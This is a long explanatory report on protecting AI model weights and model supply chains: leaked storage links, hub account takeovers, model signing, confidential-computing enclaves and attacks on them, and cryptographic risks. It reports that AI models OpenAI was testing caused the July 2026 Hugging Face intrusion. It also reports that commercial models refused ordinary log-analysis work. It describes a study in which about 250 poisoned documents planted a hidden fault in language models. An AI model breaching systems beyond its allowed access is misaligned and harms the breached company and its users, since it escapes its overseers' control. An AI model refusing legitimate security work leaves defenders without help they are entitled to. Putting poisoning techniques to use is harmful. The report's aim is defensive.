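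Marked data can also provide an early warning. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders opened the addresses and used the credentials. A lab could put similar decoys in the files it sends to a data vendor. It might then learn of a theft when someone tried a credential, without waiting for a ransom demand or a call from the vendor.

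### Microsoft's storage link

On 20 July 2020, Microsoft AI researchers published a link on GitHub so that anyone could download image-recognition models from the Azure cloud. The link gave access to the whole storage account, which also contained 38 TB of private data, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Wiz found passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages in backups of two employees' computers. Microsoft (2023) says the link exposed no customer data.

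The link was first set to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October someone extended it to October 2051. Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for exposed storage and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft disabled it two days later, 1,069 days after it was published. Copying 38 TB takes about three and a half days over a one-gigabit connection, so a thief would have had plenty of time. Neither company says whether anyone other than Wiz used the link to reach the private files.

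The link gave full control of the account, so anyone who had it could delete or overwrite the files, including the models, as well as read them. The page on GitHub told users to download a model file and load it with a script, and the file was in a format that can run code when opened. An intruder could therefore have replaced the models with malicious versions and reached the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's page. This supply chain compromise would have required no access to GitHub. Read-only permission, which is all that downloading a public model requires, would have prevented it.

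Microsoft regularly rescans all its public repositories for exposed credentials. Its scanner had found the link before Wiz did, but the company wrongly dismissed the result as a false alarm. Microsoft has since fixed that fault and expanded the checks it provides to GitHub, which now cover any Azure link that grants excessive permissions or stays valid for too long.

### Why shared links are hard to find and cancel

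Azure calls this kind of link a shared access signature, or SAS. It works like a key that anyone can copy:

1. A user who can obtain the storage account's master key chooses what the link will open (one file, a group of files or the whole account), what its holder may do there, and when it will expire.
2. Software on the user's own computer writes these choices into a web address and signs them with the master key.
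3. The user sends the address to someone or publishes it.
4. When a request arrives, the storage service checks the signature and the expiry date, then allows whatever the link permits. It doesn't check who sent the request.

Azure has no record of the link's creation, because the user's computer signs it. An administrator can't list existing links, and the account still appears private in its settings. Usage logs can help, but the administrator has to turn them on for each account and pay for them, and they record only the links that people use. Cancelling a bad link of this type means replacing the master key, which breaks every other link signed with that key. A team with a dozen partners in the middle of downloads may be reluctant to do that.

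Azure also offers links that are easier to control. One type depends on a policy stored on the server, so the owner can cancel it without replacing the master key. Another type is tied to a user's identity and lasts at most seven days. Microsoft recommends that any link last an hour or less and that the recipient's software request new ones as needed. With one-hour links, a partner downloading Kimi K3's 1.56 TB over a one-gigabit connection would need four, and the lab could stop the transfer at each renewal.

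Trend Micro investigated another Azure link that let its holder read, write, delete and list files, and worked with Microsoft to fix the problem. Document-sharing services can create the same risk. In June 2025 Business Insider found 85 Google Docs that Scale AI, a training-data supplier, had left open to anyone with the link. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the documents held instructions and training data from projects for Google, Meta and xAI, and strangers could edit some of them. Shopifreaks' *Scale AI’s Use of Public Google Docs Exposes Client and Contractor Data* (2025) reports that Scale then turned off public sharing and began an investigation.

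### Accidental publication in 2025 and 2026

Labs have made similar mistakes themselves. Winkler recounts in *Innovative and almost completely open-source* that in December 2025 an Nvidia employee accidentally uploaded a parent folder to Hugging Face, revealing the Nemotron 3 Nano model, which Nvidia was about to release anyway.

Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice in March 2026. First, the system behind its blog left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to the public, including a draft announcement of a new model. The company blamed "human error" in the system's configuration and closed off access after Fortune (2026) told it about the problem. A default setting had made uploaded files public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. Days later, a packaging error released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude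 Code, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).

Neither of Anthropic's accidents is known to have exposed any weights. But a lab that can publish half a million lines of code by mistake could presumably also publish a small model or an adapter by mistake. The systems that publish blog posts and software packages therefore need the same separation from the weights as build machines do.

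### Which controls would have prevented these leaks

Encryption in transit and at rest would not have helped in the three older cases. Meta and Mistral intended the recipients to have readable weights, and the storage service provided readable files to anyone with the Microsoft link. Encryption with a key held by the sender would have protected the employees' backups in Microsoft's account, but an approved recipient of a model needs the key.

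| Control | LLaMA and Mistral | Microsoft | Prevents or traces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access without a download | Would have prevented both leaks | Little use, since the models were meant for download | Prevents |
| Per-recipient marking | Might have identified the source | No use for a public link | Traces |
| Expiring, read-only link | Little use, because one permitted download was enough | Would have prevented tampering and shortened the exposure | Prevents some harm |
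| Link or account limited to the shared files | No use, because the shared files were what leaked | Would have protected all the private data | Prevents |
| Automatic scanning for exposed links | Little use, because the weights were already on a torrent | Could have ended the exposure sooner | Limits the damage |

An expiry date alone was a poor way for Microsoft to limit access to files it wanted to share publicly. If the researchers had let the first link lapse, it would still have been open for 442 days, and users would then have lost access to the models, which is presumably why someone extended it. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for public files, which removes this conflict because a link to an account with nothing private in it can stay open for decades.

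Hosted access does the most to protect private weights. Fortune (2025) reports that Mistral's business customers now pay for a platform with access to its open and closed models. A dishonest or careless customer can still share a login. Unauthorised users got into Claude Mythos with a contractor's help, but they used the model on servers where Anthropic could cut them off. Mistral could not cut off access to its model once its customer's employee had posted the files.

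Withholding the weights mainly burdens researchers. Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged that some research and testing is harder without the full model. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers run LLaMA in a restricted environment run by Meta, like those the RUSI report recommends for outside testers. Meta would have had to pay for the computers and support the users, which is a lot to ask for a free research model but a small expense for a frontier lab with a few dozen outside testers.

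Some partners can't send their data to a lab's servers for legal or commercial reasons, so they need to run the model on their own machines. To supply them, a lab would need hardware that can run the weights without letting the partner read them.

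## Hugging Face and the signing of model files

Theft is a minor risk for the developer of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model. Alteration is a bigger danger, because if someone changes a file on its way to the user, the user runs a model that the developer did not publish.

Most open models reach their users through a model hub such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models and datasets. Each model is a repository that holds weights, settings and sometimes code. Software usually fetches a model by its two-part name, which consists of the author's account and the model's title, according to Unit 42.

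One altered file can reach thousands of users without any of them choosing it. Software that specifies a model only by name downloads the latest version, including any altered files. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry also offer models from Hugging Face, so their cloud customers could run an altered model without visiting Hugging Face. Kaggle, Google's data science site, lists thousands of Hugging Face models. Other developers compress or retrain popular models and publish the results under new names, which may spread the change further.

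Researchers at a frontier lab may download open models for comparison or experiments. If they load a malicious model file on a machine inside the lab's network, an intruder could gain access to the network.

### The July 2026 intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI later said that AI models it was testing had caused the attack, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

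Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. At that point the company was still working out whether the breach had affected customers or partners. The company's technical reconstruction of 27 July gave more detail on internal access and customer content, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

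Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents examine more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs from going to another company.

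The alert may have been slow to reach a person. The intruder spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, and one of the company's fixes was to ensure that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day. Hugging Face also closed the weakness in its data-processing systems that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users run on the site. It also verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. The second finding is stronger because it rests on a completed check, while the first means only that nothing had turned up three days after the attack ended. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes a similar distinction, noting that the intruder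 may have been able to change a package even if no unauthorised one was released. Fireworks also reported "no evidence" after three days and later had to revise its statement. Hugging Face's finding was probably more reliable, since the company had a detailed log of what the intruder did.

Segmentation and short-lived credentials would have limited how far the intruder got, but a user who had downloaded a model that weekend would still have needed a fingerprint or signature from the model's developer to check that it was genuine. Without one, the user had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

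Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens. Someone who steals a token that allows publishing can upload a new version of a model under its developer's name without breaking into the hub's internal systems.

### Files that run code when loaded

A model file can be dangerous even if nobody queries the model. Pickle, Python's traditional format for saving data, stores a small program that rebuilds the data when someone loads the file. A malicious file can include other instructions, which run with the permissions of the person who loaded it. On a researcher's laptop, those permissions may include access to a lab's code or checkpoints.

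The main fix is a file format that can't hold a program. Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores only the weights and a block of descriptive text. PyTorch, the toolkit whose files traditionally contain pickles, now loads only weights by default. If a user turns pickle loading back on, PyTorch runs only functions from an approved list.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* says the safetensors format guarantees that no remote code will run, and that Hugging Face has offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation. The guarantee covers the file, but not the software that reads the settings supplied with it. Unit 42 found three libraries that could run those settings as code, including two that worked only with safetensors. The libraries were published by NVIDIA, Salesforce, and a team from Apple and a Swiss university.

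The publishers have fixed all three by restricting which components a model's settings can call. Unit 42 had found no malicious models using these flaws as of December 2025, although NVIDIA's seems to have existed since at least 2020. Models on Hugging Face use more than 100 Python libraries, so other libraries may have similar flaws. A lab can reduce the risk by first loading an unfamiliar model on a machine with no credentials or internet connection.

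### Abandoned account names

Unit 42 found that if an author deleted a Hugging Face account, someone else could register its username and publish a different model at the old address. Software that still used that address would then download the new owner's model.

If the original model disappears along with its author's account, users get an error and may investigate. They have less warning if the author first transfers the model to another account, for example after a company takeover. Hugging Face then redirects requests to the new address, so everything appears to work. The redirection stops when someone registers the old name.

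Unit 42 found models with abandoned names in the catalogues of Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry. It registered some of those names and published test models under them, and both services ran the models. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks models whose authors have gone. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names someone else could claim.

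Users can protect themselves by pinning a model to an exact version. The version's identifier depends on its contents, so a new owner can't publish different files under it, and the download fails instead of fetching the wrong model. For sensitive work, Unit 42 recommends scanning the model and then keeping a copy in storage that the user controls. It also advises searching code for every reference to an outside model, including those in comments and default settings. A hub could remove much of the problem by never making a used name available again.

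### How model signing works

Pinning identifies a version, but it doesn't show who made it. Model signing adds that information and lets the user check the files without relying on the hub. It has six steps:

1. The developer's software calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of every file in the model.
2. It writes each file's path and fingerprint into a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
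3. It signs the manifest with a private key and stores the result in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. The user downloads the model and the signature file, then checks that the expected developer signed the manifest.
5. The user's software recalculates every fingerprint and compares it with the manifest.
6. The software loads the model only if everything matches.

Suppose a developer publishes a model as three files: the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. An intruder then changes one line of the settings on the hub. The four-character fingerprints below are invented, and SHA-256, a common hashing method, produces fingerprints of 64 characters.

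| File | Fingerprint in the signed manifest | Fingerprint of the download |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4be1 | 4be1 |
| Settings | a907 | 1c5d |
| Tokenizer | e332 | e332 |

The second row doesn't match, so the software refuses to load the model. The intruder could edit the manifest to read 1c5d, but then the developer's signature would no longer match the manifest. The intruder could also sign the edited manifest with another key, and a user who checked only that the signature was valid, not whose it was, would accept it. The user therefore has to specify the expected signer in advance.

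Signing the whole list also prevents someone from combining genuine weights from one release with genuine settings from another. All of this works only if nobody can forge a signature, but the cryptographic weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may affect some of the signing methods in use.

### The OpenSSF specification and who uses it

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a common format for these signatures. Its model-signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The format became a formal specification in June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). It works with any model format, and one signature can cover weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets together.

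The specification lets a company sign with a key or certificate it already has, or use keyless signing, as LiteLLM now does for its releases. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues short-lived certificates for keyless signing and records each signing in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a defence against a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name. However, the log only exposes the false signature, so the company still has to watch for entries it doesn't recognise. The specification also allows a private version of the service for closed labs that might not want to reveal when they sign an unreleased model.

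NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. It has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One example is a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The catalogue marks signed models with a badge, but relying on the badge still means trusting the catalogue. To check a model independently, a user has to download the signature and run the free verification software.

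OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different arrangement that Kaggle has tried, in which the hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. OpenSSF counts Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the specification, but it also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. Staff at Google, Meta, Microsoft, Intel, IBM and Red Hat also contributed to the specification, but that doesn't mean those companies sign the models they release.

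Automatic signing is likely to reach far more developers, because they don't have to do anything. But it also lets the hub sign for any of them. An intruder who took over the signing system could alter a model and give it a valid signature in its author's name, and the author would find out only by checking the log. Developers who sign before uploading avoid this problem, since an intruder at the hub has no access to their keys. If signatures identify accounts by name and the hub lets people register abandoned names, a new owner could also sign as the previous one.

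### What hashing costs for large models

Signing takes a fraction of a second for any model, because the signature covers only the manifest. Hashing takes longer because the software has to read every byte of the model. The table is based on an assumed hashing speed of 1 GB a second for one processor core, a cautious figure for a recent server chip.

| Files | Size | One core | 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
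| NVIDIA's signed Llama 3.1 | 131 GB | About 2 minutes | About 8 seconds |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 26 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| Checkpoint of a one-trillion-parameter model | 12 TB | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 13 minutes |

Developers split large models into many files, so sixteen cores can share the work. The storage must then supply 16 GB a second, which may be too much for a single drive but is reasonable for a training cluster.

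These delays are small for a model that has just been downloaded. Hashing Kimi K3 on a single core adds about an eighth to its download time over a one-gigabit connection. The delay matters more to an inference host that loads the same model onto new machines all day. The host could verify the model once and then store it where ordinary accounts can't change it, but that would miss any later change by someone with higher privileges. Maruseac, quoted by OpenSSF, recommends checking at every use. The check takes under two minutes on 16 cores, so a frontier lab can probably do this for its most important models.

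### What a valid signature can miss

A signature shows that the files are the same as when a particular signer signed them. Some kinds of tampering therefore pass the check.

| What happened | Does the check fail? |
|---|---|
| An intruder changed a file on the hub | Yes |
| A new owner of an abandoned name published another model | Yes, if the user requires the original signer |
| An intruder replaced the current release with an older signed one | Only if the user also checks the version |
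| An intruder altered the weights before the developer signed them | No |
| An intruder signed a model with the developer's key or release system | No |
| The developer trained the model on altered data | No |

An intruder can misuse a release system to sign a malicious file, as happened when LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious version released in October. Build provenance for software has the same weakness. A lab can make such misuse harder by keeping the signing system separate from the one that trains or packages the model, and by having someone outside both approve each signature.

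Converting a model to another format also changes its files, so users can't trace them to the original developer by matching fingerprints. NVIDIA's converted version of Kimi K3, for example, can't match fingerprints of Moonshot's files. A signature from NVIDIA would show that NVIDIA produced the new files, but not that it had converted them faithfully.

The check also depends on an uncompromised machine. An intruder who controls an inference server can switch off verification, or change the weights in memory after the files have passed. Hardware attestation can help with the problem of disabled verification.

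### Altered training data

Training data is the hardest part to protect because altering a small amount of it can be enough to change a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 altered documents could plant a hidden fault in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly changed, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The altered documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

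The fault was harmless and chosen for the test. The result may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger, or for more dangerous behaviour. But it undermines the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, under which larger models would be harder to affect. A single delivery from a data vendor could easily contain 250 documents.

Signing the finished model doesn't address this. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif points out that Sigstore's signatures cover stored model files but not the origin of the training data. The draft proposes a signed chain from the data to the model's answers, which would help an investigator trace a problem but wouldn't make a bad document in the data safe.

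A data vendor's signature on each delivery would expose a change made on a transfer server, but not a document that one of the vendor's own workers wrote to cause harm. The lab therefore also needs to inspect samples and compare work from different people. Most of the text that labs collect from the web is unsigned, but a lab can record the text's fingerprints on collection and use them to detect any later change.

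Those records also help a lab recover from a bad batch of data, because they show which models trained on it and when. The *K2-Horizon* team usually kept a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. If a bad batch had entered that run at step 300,000 of 450,000, the team could have gone back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the last third of training. This works only if the batch entered at a known point. If a lab shuffles all its data together before training, the bad documents are spread through the whole run, and the lab may have to start again.

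## Encrypting weights and releasing keys only to verified hardware

A model signature lets a host detect changed files but doesn't stop it from reading them. To keep a private model secret, a lab can encrypt the weights before sending them and withhold the key until the host's hardware proves what software it is running. Unlike MOVEit's servers, which held the keys to the files they stored, the host can decrypt the weights only on machines the lab approves.

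The weights still have to be readable somewhere. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, notes that methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers are not yet practical for large models. Confidential computing instead confines the readable weights to a protected area of memory, called an enclave or a trusted execution environment. Even the machine's own operating system can't read this memory, and the hardware disables debugging tools that would reveal its contents.

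### From the lab's files to the host's memory

The process in the paper has seven steps:

1. The lab generates a random data key, usually 32 bytes long, and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The lab encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves its key service. Engineers call this wrapping. The lab then sends the encrypted weights and the wrapped key to the host, which can read neither.
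3. The host loads an approved program into an enclave. The hardware takes fingerprints of the program, the operating system beneath it and the software that started the machine.
4. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware puts the public key and the fingerprints into a report and signs it.
5. The enclave sends the report and the wrapped key to the key service. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.
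6. If they match, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only that enclave has the private key that opens it.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them over an encrypted link to the GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations.

Some designs skip the enclave on the main processor and release the key straight to the GPU, so the weights are readable in one fewer place.

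Wrapping the data key, which means encrypting it with a master key, lets the lab manage access by handling a 32-byte key instead of terabytes of weights. The lab can change the master key by wrapping the data key again, without re-encrypting the 1.56 TB of weights in a model like Kimi K3. It can also cut off a host by removing it from the approved list. But an enclave that already has the key can keep running the model until it restarts, unless the lab's program must regularly renew its permission.

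Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a cipher becomes less safe if one key encrypts too much data. AES-GCM, a standard choice, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in a single operation, so a lab would have to split Kimi K3 into at least 23 pieces. This is easy because large models already come in many files.

### What the lab still has to trust

| Stage | What the lab has to trust | What goes wrong otherwise |
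|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | Its own machines, and its deletion of spare readable copies | A thief takes a readable copy and ignores the encrypted one |
| Storing them at the host | The cipher | A thief keeps the files until someone can decrypt them |
| Signing the hardware report | The hardware maker and its signing keys | An unprotected machine passes as a protected one |
| Checking the report | The key service, the approved list and everyone who can edit it | The service releases the key to the wrong program |
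| Running the model | The enclave program, and the isolation built into the processor and GPUs | The program or the chip leaks the weights |

The host's staff, storage and ordinary login credentials don't appear in the table. An intruder like the one at Fireworks, who had the host's internal credentials, would have found encrypted files. The intruder could still have shut the model down or sent it questions, because this system protects only the weights.

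Encrypting the weights also protects them only if the lab keeps no unencrypted copies elsewhere. Training normally happens outside an enclave, so readable weights exist before encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying those copies once the encrypted version is ready or doing the final training inside an enclave. Most labs would hesitate to destroy the copies because they need checkpoints to continue training.

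### Where to keep the master key

The easiest place to keep the master key is the cloud provider's own key service, which can often check enclave reports without extra engineering. But an attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account can decrypt the weights outside any enclave after a single edit to the access policy. The cloud provider may be able to do the same. If one company runs both the host and the key service, the lab still has to trust that company, even though it uses enclaves.

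If the lab runs the key service on its own machines, the provider has no part in deciding whether to release the key. The lab then has to build the service, protect its connection to the host and check the hardware reports. A mistake in checking those reports could release the key to a fake enclave.

The lab can also run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key is generated there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key may have to stay in the memory of a machine that can never be switched off.

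Wherever the service is, it should record every key release. If a lab started 40 servers but the log shows 41 releases, the lab should investigate the extra one. For an especially dangerous model, the paper suggests keeping the service offline until someone needs it. If a lab loads such a model for one hour a week, a thief with stolen access can request the key during only one of the week's 168 hours. This won't work for a popular model whose host adds machines all day.

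### The program that sees the weights

The program inside the enclave can read the weights, so attestation protects them only if that program is trustworthy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want a small program that has as few outside components as possible and does nothing with the weights beyond what inference requires. The lab and the host should both be able to read its source code, and each should build it independently and compare the results. If only the host builds it, the lab can't tell whether the finished program matches the code it inspected.

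This is hard because software that runs large models depends on big libraries such as PyTorch. A malicious package of the kind that spread through LiteLLM could get into the enclave during the build, and the hardware would correctly report the fingerprint of the compromised software. The waiting periods and pinned versions that protect other software matter even more here. For SL4 and SL5, RAND requires the code to be specified, audited and signed in advance.

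When a lab fixes a flaw in its program, it also has to remove the flawed version from the approved list. Otherwise an intruder who controls the host can start the old program, receive the key because that version is still approved, and use the known flaw to take the weights. A lab that updates its program weekly and never removes an entry would have 52 approved versions after a year, and the weights would be only as secure as the weakest version. The lab must also withhold the key from any enclave running in debug mode, which lets an operator watch the program work.

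### Systems in use

NVIDIA first built this protection into a GPU with the H100. Its next generation of GPUs, Blackwell, can also encrypt the traffic between GPUs, which matters because a frontier model is too large for one GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover the links between GPUs, so it is incomplete for the largest models.

NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA launches Vera Rubin architecture at CES 2026* reports that it encrypts every connection among the rack's processors. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the platform has entered production and lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. In 2024,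 RAND considered the technology unready for production. That judgement is now out of date for the hardware, but a provider that offers protected machines may still run most of its work on ordinary ones.

NVIDIA has also published a reference design for running a lab's private model on a customer's premises. It follows much the same steps as above, with components from Canonical and Fortanix. The customer controls what goes into the model and where the answers go. The design hides the inputs and answers from the lab and the weights from the customer. This would suit the partners who can't send their data to a lab's servers. Google has offered Gemini on servers in customers' own data centres since 2025, using confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs.

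Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone, is the best-known large deployment of a related idea. The phone encrypts each request so that only a server running publicly logged software can read it, and Apple publishes that software for outsiders to inspect. The phone checks the server before sending it anything secret, as the key service does before releasing keys to model weights. Apple's system shows that such checks can work for consumers at large scale. But Apple designs the chips, runs the servers and supplies the software, so the system doesn't show whether a lab can hide a model from another company that runs the data centre.

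*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the architecture that protects users' questions can also protect model weights, since a thief would have to break the same protections. But an attacker could justify spending far more to steal weights, because a single theft gives away the whole model, while breaking into one server might expose some conversations.

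Most of what AI companies say publicly about their own use of confidential computing concerns customers' data. Cohere's *Security Model*, for example, describes a service that hides prompts and responses from the operator of the underlying machines. When Anthropic announced the 2025 paper, it listed weight security as a main reason to adopt confidential inference, but said it was "researching and building" the technology, not that it had deployed it.

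Using several kinds of chip adds to the work. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Google and Amazon as well as NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's protection covers only its own chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching a chip that lacks built-in protection to an enclave on the main processor. They warn that this is not fully secure, partly because the data travels to the chip unencrypted.

### What the protection costs in speed

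The performance cost used to be a good reason to leave this protection off. On current hardware it no longer is, at least for answering requests. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compares the same machine with confidential computing on and off:

| Work | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, with patched software | 1 | Under 1 per cent |
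| Answering requests, mixture-of-experts model | 4 | About 1.5 per cent |
| Answering requests, mixture-of-experts model | 8 | About 3 per cent |
| Training | 8 | 10 to 13 per cent |

At a 3 per cent slowdown, a lab with 1,000 eight-GPU servers would need about 30 more to handle the same traffic. Those servers would be expensive, but would cost much less than losing the model. The decision is harder for training, because labs are racing to release models and a slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent would add roughly 9 to 13 days to a 90-day run.

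Almost all the slowdown comes from encrypting the data that GPUs send one another, while the calculations run at nearly full speed. The multi-GPU results come from well-configured machines that spent most of their time generating answers. Reading a long prompt requires more traffic between chips at once, so a service that summarises long documents would probably slow down by more than 3 per cent. A host can reduce the slowdown by spreading a model over no more GPUs than the model needs.

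Loading the weights takes extra time too. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that found that transfers between the main processor and the GPU were an important source of delay, and another study in which machines swapped models faster without the protection. If encrypted transfers run at 4 GB a second, loading Kimi K3 takes about six and a half minutes. That hardly matters to a host that serves one large model for weeks, but it might matter to a company like Fireworks, which has thousands of customers' models to swap in and out.

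The Blackwell measurements stop at eight GPUs, so they don't show how much overhead protection adds on a 72-GPU rack. The rise from 1.5 to 3 per cent can't reliably be extrapolated to Rubin, which has different links and newer encryption hardware. Frontier training runs also use many racks, and traffic between them crosses networks outside the protected rack, so it needs separate encryption, which adds its own overhead.

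### Attacks on protected hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections, and the most serious recent results came from researchers with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail. The team used equipment that cost under $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD servers, including keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. TEE.fail also showed that an attacker with such keys could undermine NVIDIA's attestation and run AI workloads that appear protected but are not.

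A few weeks earlier, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had published Battering RAM, which used a device costing about $50 to defeat Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD replied to both results that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind.

Leaving physical attacks out of scope is reasonable for a bank worried about hackers, but it leaves an AI lab seriously exposed. The host's staff have physical access to a rented server, and the system is meant to avoid trusting the host. In 2024, RAND made protection against physical attack a condition of using enclaves at SL4 and SL5. Current processors don't meet that condition on their own, so the lab also needs locked cages, cameras and guards who don't work for the host.

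Other attacks needed no physical access. RMPocalypse, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in October 2025, let someone who controlled the host's software break into AMD's protected areas. StackWarp, published in January 2026 by the CISPA research centre in Germany, also defeated AMD's protection through software. AMD issued fixes for both. An intruder who takes over the host remotely can exploit such flaws, so they deserve quick attention even though chipmakers can fix them.

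A fix helps only if the key service requires it. Hardware reports include version numbers for the chip's internal software, so the lab can refuse keys to any machine that hasn't installed the update. This may put hundreds of servers out of service until the host updates them, which will tempt someone to allow an exception.

Approving individual machines would also reduce the damage from a stolen signing key. An ordinary check establishes that a report came from a genuine chip, but not whose data center the chip is in. If the lab records the identity of every processor it approves and releases decryption keys only to those, an attacker can't obtain them with a signing key taken from a second-hand server and would have to extract one from an approved machine. A lab with a few large hosts can keep such a list fairly easily.

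### Why recorded traffic matters

Weights and keys also have to cross networks. When two machines open an encrypted connection, they use signatures to prove their identities and a procedure called key agreement to create a shared secret. They then use that secret to encrypt the data with a fast cipher.

Someone who records the connection can't read it today, but if a way to break the key agreement is found later, they can recover the secret from the recording and decrypt everything that followed. Upgrading the network then would not protect the recording. The NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for code-breaking and protecting government secrets, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Storing the data is easy, because Kimi K3's weights would fit on one consumer hard drive.

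Most encrypted company data loses value while a thief waits to break the encryption, because passwords change and old invoices stop mattering. A lab can't change a trained model's weights the way it changes a password, although the weights do lose value as better models appear. A 2026 model would probably earn a thief little in 2036, but it might still have dangerous abilities that its developer had kept behind safeguards, and it could show how the lab built its later models. A thief who breaks the encryption within a year or two gets something close to a current model.

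Encrypting the weights before sending them helps because someone who breaks the connection's encryption finds files that are still encrypted under the data key. The weak point is then the short message in step 6, which delivers that key to the enclave. An eavesdropper who has recorded both the files and this message needs only to break the message's protection to read the weights. A lab should therefore upgrade its key service before its bulk transfers, and the upgrade should cover the enclave's temporary key pair as well as the connection.

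The cipher that encrypts the files is a smaller concern. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the cipher that protects most stored data. That version had fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one, and the attack affected no system in use.

### The December 2026 findings

The concern about recorded traffic used to depend on quantum computers, which may one day break the usual methods of key agreement and signing. It became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so no software patch will remove them. The companies had told the US government before the announcement.

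OpenAI and Anthropic say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms or revealed whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. Ma (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the most likely candidates are the older systems that quantum computers also threaten. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings and advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Those algorithms protect most internet connections, so his advice does little to identify which systems are affected.

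The companies moved their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the federal government's deadline is 2030, which an executive order had already brought forward from 2035. The companies' new schedule is more informative than their statements, because companies don't normally rush a change like this through every system for a threat they consider only theoretical. Two labs also made their discoveries independently, which makes it more plausible that a third could do the same without telling anyone.

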